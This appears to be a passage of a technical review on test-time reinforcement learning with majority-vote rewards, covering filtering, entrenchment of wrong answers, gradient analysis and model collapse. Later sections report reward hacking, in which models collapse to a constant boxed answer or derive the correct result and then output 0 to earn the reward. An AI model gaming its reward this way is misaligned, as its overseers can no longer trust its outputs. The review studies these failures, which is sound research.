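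Removing the filter lowered the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 49.07 to 47.35, and its average on general reasoning tests from 31.15 to 26.69. (The paper's text puts the second drop at more than six points, but these figures give 4.5.) The untrained model scored 26.34 on the general tests, so training without the filter raised that score by only 0.35 points. Huang, Yu and colleagues attribute the drops to ambiguous and ill-posed questions that the filter would have removed. That is plausible for questions a model writes itself, but the experiment removed both of the filter's bounds at once, so it can't show which one matters.

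The majority labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. The Solver from the end of the first round correctly answered 59% of the first round's questions and 47% of the third round's. The table shows the accuracy of the majority labels after each round of 15 training steps. These figures are estimates because two outside models, GPT-4o and Gemini, supplied the reference answers in separate checks.

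| Training steps | Correct labels according to GPT-4o | Correct labels according to Gemini | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.06 |
| 30 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.44 |
| 45 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.12 |
| 60 | not reported | 42.2% | 46.52 |

The model scored highest when fewer than half of its labels were correct, by Gemini's count, and its score dropped in the next round. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were still correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues conclude that wrong labels alone don't explain the decline. R-Zero's middle band therefore gives up some label accuracy to keep problems the model can learn more from, and this tradeoff helped the 4-billion-parameter model for three rounds.

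R-Few, a follow-up method, also selects tasks of medium difficulty, drawing them from both model-written and human-written questions (*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, 2025).

### Choosing problems before the vote

Filtering by vote share saves no sampling, because a program has to collect the rollouts before it can count their votes. *SelectTTRL* (Li, Yue and Gao, 2026) instead selects problems using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. The method first records activations for correct and incorrect answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction associated with correctness. The model then writes one solution to each new problem, and the program measures how closely the model's activations align with that direction.

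This score is only a rough guide to which problems a model can solve. Its rank correlation with accuracy, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking, averaged 0.45 across four mathematics benchmarks. The method also needs labelled questions, although none come from the training problems.

Li and colleagues rank the problems by this score and run TTRL on those between the 25th and 60th percentiles. They reason that the model has little left to learn from the easiest problems, while the hardest are more likely to produce wrong majorities. On AIME 2024, this leaves 11 of the 30 problems. Unlike the SRT experiment, theirs then tests the model on every problem, including those it didn't train on. The table gives pass@1 in percent after training on all problems, on the selected 35%, and on a random 35%.

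| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B: all / selected / random | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: all / selected / random |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 87.2 / 86.6 / 86.7 | 78.3 / 78.6 / 77.7 |
| GPQA | 51.3 / 50.7 / 51.0 | 35.0 / 35.6 / 36.8 |
| MMLU-Pro STEM | 76.6 / 75.8 / 75.4 | 65.3 / 64.2 / 63.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.4 / 38.8 / 36.0 | 21.0 / 18.3 / 15.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.5 / 19.8 / 17.7 | 16.5 / 12.1 / 9.0 |
| AMC | 67.9 / 66.0 / 63.9 | 50.2 / 48.3 / 46.1 |

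Training on all the problems gave a higher pass@1 than training on the selected ones in ten of the twelve comparisons. The selection beat a random choice in nine of twelve, so some problems seem to be more useful for training than others. In nine of twelve, it also beat a rule that chose the questions whose answers had the highest perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model's own predictions. Concentrating on the most uncertain problems was therefore no better than using the selection.

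Li and colleagues emphasise a more favourable result. With greedy decoding on AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 43.3% after training on the selected problems and 36.7% after training on all of them. The difference is two problems out of 30, and training on all the problems gives the higher score when results are averaged over 16 rollouts per problem. The main benefit of SelectTTRL is that it saves computation by skipping the repeated sampling and training on 65% of the problems, usually with a loss of only a few points.

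These results don't directly test a vote-share filter, because the activation score isn't a vote share. The accuracy figures also cover the whole benchmark, without separating the problems that the method skipped. Still, the gap on AIME suggests that leaving out most of a small, hard test set lowers accuracy.

### Can a model learn from the hardest problems?

Zuo and colleagues list the lack of a filter as one possible reason for TTRL's failures. They argue that votes on problems too far beyond the model's prior knowledge can't provide a useful signal, and that TTRL has no mechanism for starting with easier problems. To examine this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels.

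Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 45 points at the easiest level, by 43 and 40 at the next two, by 26 at the fourth and by 17 at the hardest. The starting scores at the easiest and hardest levels were similar, 25.9% and 22.3%, so less room to improve can't explain the smaller gain on hard problems. Training shortened solutions by 73% at the easiest level but by only 44% at the hardest, so some of the difference may come from the model learning to finish its solutions, which probably accounts for part of the overall gain too.

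Zuo and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that the model lacked the knowledge to learn from harder problems. But accuracy at the hardest level still rose from 22.3% to 39.2% without a filter or any easier problems in the training set. Filtering out that level would have lost this gain, although training on the other levels might have recovered part of it.

Some failures on hard problems come from the training settings. In two unsuccessful runs on AIME 2024, the entropy of the model's outputs stayed high throughout training. Zuo and colleagues attribute these failures to unsuitable temperature and batch-size settings, and say that small, difficult datasets need more passes. With better settings, Qwen2.5-Math-7B more than tripled its AIME score, so someone who saw only the failed runs might wrongly discard the dataset as too hard.

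Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) object to filtering out difficult problems because it limits how far a model's reasoning can improve. Their objection is stronger for the training they discuss, which uses rewards that check correctness, than for training on majority votes. If no rollout is correct, every gold reward is zero, so keeping a very hard problem mostly wastes computation and has no effect on the model until a correct solution appears. Under the majority reward, some answer wins even when all the rollouts are wrong, and training reinforces that wrong answer.

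## Do wrong majority answers become entrenched or get corrected?

Each update that rewards a wrong majority answer makes that answer more likely, so it should win the next vote by a wider margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and warns that a model becomes harder to correct once it has settled on the wrong answer. The title of *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to the same failure.

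Yet training on majority answers usually raises accuracy. *CoRE* (2026) reports that TTRL improved accuracy over the untrained models by an average of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark. Part of such a gain comes from models more reliably giving answers that the majority vote already had right. To find out whether a model also corrects its wrong majorities, researchers have to track those problems separately or compare the model's final accuracy with the accuracy of the original vote.

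### The argument for entrenchment

Researchers in image classification described this problem before anyone trained language models on majority votes. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call it confirmation bias. A network that trains on its own wrong predictions becomes more confident in them and then tends to be hard to change.

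Arazo and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with gold labels for 4,000 images and pseudo-labels for the rest. The pseudo-labels were the network's own class probabilities, updated after each pass through the data. The plain version of this method fitted its own predictions closely and misclassified 11.40% of the held-out images. Adding mixup lowered the error to 7.16%. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions, which discourages extreme confidence. With only 500 gold labels, the error was 32.10% even with mixup, and the researchers added a requirement that every batch contain a minimum number of images with gold labels.

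The drop from 11.40% to 7.16% is only indirect evidence of confirmation bias, because mixup can also help a network for other reasons. But the classifiers had some gold labels to help correct their errors, and a language model trained only on majority answers has none.

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the argument as a proposition about language models. If a model trains on the majority reward, the probability of its most likely answer to a problem converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

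The proposition depends on three simplifying assumptions:

- The model is "tabular", meaning that every possible output to every problem has its own adjustable score. Training on one problem then has no effect on any other.
- Training follows a smooth path of infinitely small steps, without the noise that comes from sampling a limited number of rollouts.
- The penalty for moving away from the original model is too small to matter.

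Their formula for how fast an output's probability changes shows why the leading answer keeps gaining. Let $p$ be the probability of the leading answer, let $p_j$ be the probabilities of its rivals, and treat each answer as a single output. Under the majority reward, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2\left[(1-p)^2 + \sum_j p_j^2\right].$$

The right side stays positive until $p$ reaches 1, and it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. For a model that gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the leader gains at a rate of 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.13), or 0.095 per unit of training time. If the leader has only 0.2 and eight rivals have 0.1 each, the rate is 0.029, less than a third as fast. A weak wrong majority therefore takes longer to become entrenched, which leaves more time for something else to correct it. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, narrows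 the difference but doesn't remove it.)

With sampling noise, the second most likely answer can win a close vote, and the next update then makes that answer more likely. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) also describes this feedback as a race between the leading answers, for a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers.

The tabular assumption is the hardest to defend, because a real language model uses the same parameters for every problem. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also report results that don't look like steady entrenchment. They compared TTRL with GRPO trained on gold labels, using three models and seven benchmarks, and the scores never differed by more than one percentage point. They report that performance under the majority reward collapses as training continues, which they explain with their proposition. The close scores show that a model can learn a lot before the collapse.

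### How errors can cancel across a batch

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that looking at one problem at a time is misleading. A training step adds up the gradients (the directions in which to move the parameters) from a batch of problems, then moves the shared parameters once. A wrong label affects one term of the sum, and the other terms also change how the model answers that problem.

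One experiment measured how much a single label matters by taking a small step along one problem's gradient and recording the change in the model's output. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the step changed the output on that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another problem's gradient did. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for between 0.09% and 0.38% of the change in the output on that problem for two Qwen3 models, and for 0.83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 64 problems.

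A problem with a wrong label can therefore benefit from training on the other problems in its batch. Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority answer on 76 problems in its first training batch. Wilson and colleagues calculate that, to a first approximation, the majority-vote update still made a correct rollout more likely on 82% of them.

This only helps if the whole update points in a useful direction. Wilson and colleagues compare it with the gold update, which is the update that gold labels would have produced from the same rollouts:

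$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

$G_{\text{mv}}$ is the majority-vote update and $G_{\text{gold}}$ is the gold update. The shrinkage $\beta$ is the fraction of the gold update missing from the majority-vote update, and the misdirection $E_\perp$ is the part of the majority-vote update at right angles to the gold update. Shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, slowing training without changing its direction, while misdirection moves the model in a different direction.

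Random mistakes in the rewards mostly shrink the update. Suppose each gold reward $r$, which is 0 or 1, is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected reward is then $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$. Subtracting the average reward removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)G_{\text{gold}}$, where $G_{\text{gold}}$ is the gold update. If 20% of the rewards are wrong, the expected update points in the same direction as the gold update and is 60% as long.

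The amount of misdirection depends on whether the errors from different problems reinforce each other. If $R_\perp$ is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of the gold update, then

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of problems in the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is now the fraction of them with a wrong majority answer. The misdirecting error from one problem has typical size $s_e$, and one problem's gold gradient has typical size $s_g$. The coherence $\rho_e$ measures how much the errors from different problems point the same way on average, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the gold gradients.

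If errors point in unrelated directions, $\rho_e$ is zero and they partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number. Gold gradients share a direction, so in large batches their sum grows almost in proportion to the number of problems. The errors become small by comparison, however many labels are wrong. If the errors also share a direction, their sum grows as fast as the gold signal, and a larger batch doesn't shrink them relative to it.

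The table shows the angle between the two updates when half the labels are wrong, $s_e$ equals $s_g$, there is no shrinkage, and the gold coherence is 0.02, which is close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured.

| Problems per batch | Errors share no direction | Errors as coherent as the gold gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32° | 34° |
| 256 | 16° | 28° |
| 4,096 | 4° | 27° |

Errors cancel very little in a batch of 16 problems, so the kind of error makes little difference. SRT's main experiments used 16 problems per step, so the argument about cancellation applies less well to a single SRT step than to Wilson and colleagues' batches of 256. Unrelated errors can also cancel over successive steps if they stay unrelated.

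### Do the errors share a direction?

Wilson and colleagues tested this by computing both updates from the same rollouts. They recorded a compressed gradient for each rollout, so they could recalculate the update under any reward without generating new solutions.

Even two gold updates don't point in exactly the same direction if they come from different problems. To get a realistic standard for judging the majority-vote update, the researchers therefore split the problems into two halves and measured the cosine of the angle between the gold updates from each half. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

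They then corrected for the noise that comes from having a limited number of problems:

$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}.$$

$X$ is the cosine between the majority-vote update on one half and the gold update on the other. $Y$ is the cosine between the two gold updates, and $Z$ is the cosine between the two majority-vote updates. The result estimates how closely the majority-vote and gold updates would align if the batch were extremely large. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

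| Model | Gold with gold | Majority with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

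On all five models, the expected majority-vote update matched the gold direction within the margin of error. That margin is wide for the Llama models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it extends down to a cosine of 0.921, which is an angle of 23° between the update and the gold direction.

The majority-vote errors showed almost no common direction across problems. On problems where Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority answer, the average cosine between gold gradients from different problems was 0.0066. For the majority-vote errors it was 0.0002, about as low as for a random reward (0.0007). All three values are small, but even a small shared component adds up over hundreds of problems.

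To separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their coherence, Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the gold rewards for rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version they chose the flips at random. In another they marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as correct, so the errors favored short solutions on every problem. The table gives the corrected cosine between each version's update and the unaltered gold update.

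| Share of rewards flipped (approximate) | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips left the direction intact, while flips based on length shifted it and eventually reversed it. The flipping rule is deliberately extreme, so the experiment shows what coherent errors can do but not how often they occur. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of this model's rollouts, with a corrected cosine of 0.997.

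The main comparison covers only 164 of the 256 problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, because there is no gold gradient to compare with when every rollout gets the same gold reward. The 92 excluded problems include some on which no rollout was correct, where the majority reward can only reinforce a wrong answer.

When Wilson and colleagues put all 256 problems back, the corrected cosine was 0.985, with an interval from 0.940 to 1.073, so the expected direction was still consistent with the gold direction. But the majority-vote update grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the gold update, and $R_\perp$ rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The hopeless problems made each step much noisier but didn't push training in a consistent wrong direction.

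### What happens to wrong majorities during training?

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, once with gold labels and once with majority answers, using the same 256 problems at each step in both runs. They then tested the model on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training set, with 64 rollouts per problem.

Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of the 66 (19.7%). Some votes would change by chance, but between two separate sets of 32 rollouts from the trained model, only 7.3% of wrong majorities became right. Training also turned 3 of the 68 correct majorities into wrong ones, fewer than resampling alone would suggest.

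The model never trained on these problems, so the corrections must come from learning on other problems. This supports the argument about shared parameters, but it also means the experiment can't show how often a model corrects a wrong answer it has repeatedly been rewarded for.

TTRL gives evidence on whether wrong majorities get corrected because it trains and tests on the same problems. Its accuracy rises above the initial maj@k, as described earlier, which couldn't happen if training only made each problem's leading answer certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Zuo and colleagues found this rise on every benchmark they checked, using 64 rollouts per problem. On MATH-500, majority-vote accuracy improved from 66.4% to 85.2%, according to figures that Wilson and colleagues take from the TTRL results. This is a net gain of 94 problems out of 500, so many wrong majorities must have changed to the correct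 answer.

On MATH-500, the accuracy curve also stayed close to that of a model trained on the same test problems with gold labels. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish solutions and state answers clearly, as with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A vote can go wrong because too few rollouts reach an answer, and the model can fix that without correcting a mathematical mistake.

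Other results look more like entrenchment. Wang, Wang and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC. The model solved some problems that its initial vote had missed, but on others it lost a correct initial majority or became less accurate. They attribute these failures to repeated rewards for wrong majorities. After TTRL on AIME 2024, Zhou and colleagues' model solved each training problem either every time or never. The tabular proposition predicts this result, and a small training set makes it more likely because the same wrong labels can come up repeatedly. Wilson and colleagues expect their cancellation argument to fail when training revisits the same problems until the errors accumulate.

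Wrong majority answers also accumulated somewhat in the paper's own run. The average majority reward on the training problems started 0.09 above the average accuracy, and the gap grew to 0.15 under majority-vote training. The gap stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 when the model trained on gold labels. So under majority-vote training, a growing share of the model's rollouts matched wrong majority answers, even though the model corrected some of these answers on the test.

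The gold-label run also ended ahead. The table shows the change in accuracy on all of MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| Training reward | Gain from a single attempt (maj@1) | Gain from a vote of 64 (maj@64) | Final maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 23.7 points | 2.6 points | 77.2% |
| Gold label | 26.2 points | 9.9 points | 84.5% |

Majority-vote training captured most of the improvement in single attempts, but only about a quarter of the improvement in the vote. This suggests that it was much better at making the model give its existing most common answer reliably than at changing what that answer was.

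The runs can separate even if their expected updates point in the same direction, because small errors can add up over many steps. Wilson and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.030 between the errors from steps 3 to 11, compared with 0.400 for the gold gradients. Assuming the total error after $T$ steps grows as $T^a$, they estimated $a$ at 0.594. Randomly reversing the directions of the errors gave 0.540, and the gold gradients gave 0.762. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than they would by chance, but much more slowly than the gold gradients.

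Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't clearly close the gap between the two rewards at step 10. This fits the idea that noise within individual steps isn't the main cause of the gap, but it doesn't show what is.

The training evidence is also limited to short runs of one model, with two runs for each reward. At step 10, even two gold updates from different problems agreed poorly, and the researchers have no explanation. After step 15, the majority-vote model's entropy rose sharply, but they did not analyze that stage. The gradient measurements cover more models, but they describe the gradient's direction before the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, rescales it. These measurements establish that many wrong labels can do little harm to an individual update, but not that a long training run is safe.

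### Could the gains come from something else?

A rise in accuracy may have little to do with the information in the votes. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge, citing Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* (2025), that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. Many of the largest gains in this literature come from Qwen models, and the only model in Wilson and colleagues' training runs is also a Qwen model.

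A reward unrelated to correctness has no reason to push a model in the direction that gold labels would, yet it can apparently improve a Qwen model's score. The direction of an update therefore can't fully explain score gains, and good labels aren't the only way to get them. The model might, for example, be finishing its solutions more often or using a style of reasoning it already knows.

Zuo and colleagues also applied TTRL to other model families, and every score in the table below rose. These gains make this explanation less convincing as a complete account. The table gives pass@1 before and after training, in percent.

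| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 → 13.3 | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 1.3 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 28.9 | 52.4 → 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 1.9 → 2.5 | 16.3 → 22.9 | 42.3 → 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 |

SRT's results suggest the same. SRT raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 52.7% to about 58.5% on MATH-500, while training with gold labels raised it to 59.0%, according to values that Wilson and colleagues read from SRT's published graphs. Neither result replaces a direct control, which would train the same model with majority rewards and with random rewards for the same number of steps to show how much of the gain depends on the vote.

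Gains could also come from leaked test problems. If a model saw a benchmark's problems and answers during its original training, later training could make it recall those answers more readily. A wrong majority could then become right without any new reasoning.

Wilson and colleagues checked for overlap between MATH-500 and the 29,000 problems in their own training set. Among the 134 hardest test problems, one was an exact match and two were very similar, and removing all three barely changed the rate of repairs. This rules out direct copying from the reinforcement-learning data, but the check did not cover Qwen3's much larger pretraining data, which may also contain test problems. Testing on problems written after a model's release would avoid most of this uncertainty.

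### When the same behavior wins on many prompts

Errors on unrelated mathematics problems may cancel out, but some errors recur across many prompts. Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote training to do worst on these recurring errors, such as widely shared misconceptions. They did not train a model on a set of questions that elicit these errors.

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether models refuse harmful requests, which is a different kind of shared behavior. They ran TTRL on five instruction-tuned models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, using a mixture of AMC problems and harmful requests, and then measured how often each model gave unsafe responses to requests it had not trained on.

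They conclude that TTRL strengthens a model's existing tendencies, so a mostly safe model becomes safer and a mostly unsafe one less safe. Their results support the claim about safe models better than the claim about unsafe ones. Unsafe responses became less common in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and request set, stayed the same in one and increased in one. In three of the 15, most responses were unsafe at the start. The share of unsafe responses rose in one of these three, barely changed in another and fell to zero in the third.

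Khattar and colleagues suggest that the way the program counts votes favors refusals. The program uses the end of each response as the answer. Refusals often end in similar phrases, so their votes add up, while unsafe responses end in many different ways and split the vote. This could also explain how the model that started out unsafe became completely safe, since refusals can win with far fewer than half the rollouts if the other responses all end differently.

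Accuracy on AMC math problems also ended lower in all 15 combinations than after TTRL on those problems alone, even though the researchers trained longer to compensate for the added requests. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 22.0% to 31.5% when trained on AMC problems alone, but ended between 18.1% and 21.7% when the mixture included harmful requests.

When Khattar and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with ordinary instructions, unsafe responses became more common in all three models they report results for. They suggest that rewarding the models for following instructions made them more willing to comply in general. TTRL on mathematics alone had little effect on safety in most cases.

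These findings fit Wilson and colleagues' account, since a general tendency to refuse or comply could plausibly push the gradients from many prompts in the same direction. Khattar and colleagues did not measure gradients, so this connection is a hypothesis. They also trained on batches of only eight prompts, which leaves little room for even unrelated errors to cancel out.

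## Why can training end with the same answer to every question?

A single number can win the vote on many mathematics problems, just as a standard refusal can win the vote on many harmful requests. Suppose a model answers "1" to every problem. All its rollouts agree, so each one matches the majority answer and earns the full reward of 1. A model that solved every problem correctly would earn the same reward. With gold labels, answering "1" every time would earn a reward only on problems whose answer is 1.

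Shafayat and colleagues describe giving the same answer to every question as an optimal solution to SRT's training objective, which rewards agreement whether or not the answer is correct. They call the result reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure.

An entrenched mistake differs from a full collapse, in which the model's answer no longer depends on the question. A model that adds 1/6 twice to find the chance of rolling a six in two rolls gets that problem wrong, but it can still get the next one right. The majority reward can't undo a full collapse, because a unanimous vote leaves every advantage at zero.

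### How a constant answer could take over

The collapse to a single answer could start with split-vote problems. Suppose a model habitually answers "1" in 3 of its 32 rollouts on every problem. On an easy problem where 24 rollouts reach the correct answer, "1" loses the vote, and each "1" gets an advantage of −0.75. On a hard problem where no other answer appears more than twice, "1" wins with three votes, and each "1" gets an advantage of +0.91. If a batch contains as many of these hard problems as easy ones, training slightly strengthens the habit.

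The pushes towards "1" also favour the same answer on every problem, so they may not cancel out. In the gradient measurements by Wilson and colleagues, unrelated errors mostly cancelled out, but errors that followed one rule on every problem did not. This account of how collapse starts is only a hypothesis, since SRT's experiments don't track how the constant answer first gets votes.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the usual argument for entrenchment, assuming that each problem's leading answer never changes. Under that assumption, the model settles on one answer for each problem. The argument doesn't predict that the model will give the same answer to every problem, because that would require the leading answer to change on almost all of them.

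### What happened when SRT trained on DAPO

In SRT's run on DAPO, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the held-out tests at first rose about as fast as it did with gold labels. It peaked at around 400 to 600 steps, and then the majority reward jumped while accuracy fell sharply. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the base model, jumped at the same point. SRT's penalty for this drift had a coefficient of only 0.001 and didn't prevent the collapse.

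By step 1,200, the model ended its response to every problem with `\boxed{1}`, and the text before that was close to random, so token entropy was high while answer entropy was almost zero. The reward depends only on the final answer, so once the model always gave the same one, the reward was the same whether or not the rest of the text was coherent.

At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes 1,087 steps, so accuracy started to fall before the model had seen every problem once. Repeated rewards for the same wrong answer to the same problem can't explain the drop. The model must have learned something that carried over to problems it hadn't seen.

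The same model also collapsed on the 12,000 problems from MATH, but only after more than two passes, or 1,500 steps. Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH. Both results fit Shafayat and colleagues' suggestion that harder problems bring on collapse sooner, although the two datasets may also differ in other relevant ways.

### Correct reasoning with the wrong final answer

A collapsed model doesn't always write nonsense. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with the majority reward. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps.

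In two published excerpts from rollouts at step 846, the model works out the correct answer but then gives 0 as its final answer, and it earns the full reward both times. In one, it calculates that a sucrose solution of a given concentration takes 68.4 g of sucrose. In the other, it derives $\tau_0/k$ as the maximum speed of a wheel that a torque $\tau_0$ turns against a resistance of $k\omega$.

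The model had just worked out the correct answers, so a mistaken belief about chemistry or mechanics can't explain the ones it gave instead. These two examples are hard to explain except as reward hacking, though they don't show how often this happened.

### Which models and data resist collapse?

Rahman and colleagues trained several Qwen and Llama models, each on 1,024 problems with a vote over 16 rollouts. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematics in its pretraining, made lasting gains with the majority reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed on science questions, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became less accurate on mathematics even as its reward rose.

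Their training problems had already passed a filter that used gold labels to keep only those the untrained model solved at least once in 16 attempts, but not every time. This removed many problems on which the majority answer was bound to be wrong, so majority voting may do worse on a dataset without this filter. When He and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on DAPO, it collapsed within 400 steps. Extra mathematics in pretraining may delay collapse, but it doesn't always prevent it.

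A model's training before reinforcement learning also affected the result. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the finished solutions. Under the majority reward, only the versions trained on reasoning traces improved substantially. The best of these had first trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

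They attribute this benefit to faithfulness, meaning that the written reasoning supports the final answer. A response that derives 68.4 g and then answers 0 is an extreme case of unfaithful reasoning. But training on reasoning traces probably also made the model better at mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show that faithfulness alone prevents collapse.

### How long can the improvement last?

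He et al. argue that collapse is a general limit on rewards that a model computes from its own outputs. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with the majority reward, its accuracy at first matched or beat that of training with gold labels, but then fell while the reward kept rising.

They also tested five rewards of this kind with different temperatures, batch sizes, drift penalties and numbers of rollouts. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed at roughly 1,000 steps. SRT's run on the easiest third of DAPO didn't collapse, but it lasted only about 1,090 steps.

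How the model collapses depends on the reward. Rewarding responses that have high probability under the model tends to make them very short, while rewarding low entropy often fills them with repeated tokens.

Collapse can happen in code reasoning as well as on mathematics and science questions. Wilson and colleagues cite *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin and colleagues, 2026) among the studies in which such rewards helped at first and then led to collapse. If a vote compares what programs return, a program that returns 0 for every input would be the equivalent of a constant answer.

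Some models train much longer than others before they collapse. He et al. measure this with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. At that point, the majority reward differs from the gold reward on more than 99% of rollouts. In practice, nearly all the rollouts for each problem agree on a wrong answer, though not necessarily the same one for every problem.

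Seven base models collapsed at steps ranging from 34 to 383. Those that lasted longer also tended to gain more when He and colleagues trained them with gold labels. The first model to collapse gained 0.4 points on AIME 2024, and the last gained 17.1. A short run with the majority reward could therefore help a team choose a base model before full training. With suitable settings, the short run used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for a standard run with gold labels.

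He et al. say that this measure needs no gold labels, but calculating reward accuracy requires them. A team without labels would need a substitute, such as the step at which the vote share jumps, and would have to check whether it predicts anything. Five of the seven models are from the Qwen family, so there is little evidence about other families.

He and colleagues expect rewards based on an actual check of the answer to last longer. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had the model check its own solutions using a separate prompt. Reward accuracy dropped at about step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the gold reward kept rising. Checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one, so the approach may not work as well on problems whose answers are hard to check.

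### Why is training on a small test set more stable?

Shafayat and colleagues also ran SRT on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and accuracy stayed high. The model still settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, but those answers must have differed between problems, or accuracy would have collapsed.

They propose that the model quickly settles on an answer to each of the 30 problems. All the rollouts then agree, so the reward stops changing the model. A large dataset, however, keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts disagree, so the reward keeps pushing the model toward agreement. Giving the same answer to every problem is a simple way to make the rollouts agree.

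He et al. tested the effect of dataset size by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. Every run had 600 steps with 32 problems per step. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Across three random seeds, every run with 512 problems collapsed and none with 32 did. The KL divergence from the base model was also about twice as high with 512 problems as with 32.

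The run with 512 problems went through its dataset about 37 times and still collapsed, so a constant supply of new problems can't be the whole explanation. The number of different problems may matter more. A model can learn a separate answer for each of 32 problems, but with 512, giving the same answer to all of them may be an easier way to reach agreement.

The limit probably depends on the model and the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B didn't collapse during ten passes (about 570 steps) of SRT on 919 older AIME problems.

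A stable training run can still end with wrong answers. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding low entropy instead of agreement with a majority vote. The model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made its original answer more likely.

Training on wrong answers can still improve accuracy on other problems. In one experiment, training on 32 problems selected so that almost every majority answer was wrong improved accuracy on AIME 2024. The improvement can't have come from correct labels, which is another reason to be careful about treating higher accuracy as evidence that the votes were right.

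### Stopping early or freezing the labels

The simplest protection is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the gold labels to track accuracy on them. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so the held-out problems were enough to choose a good stopping point for all the test sets.

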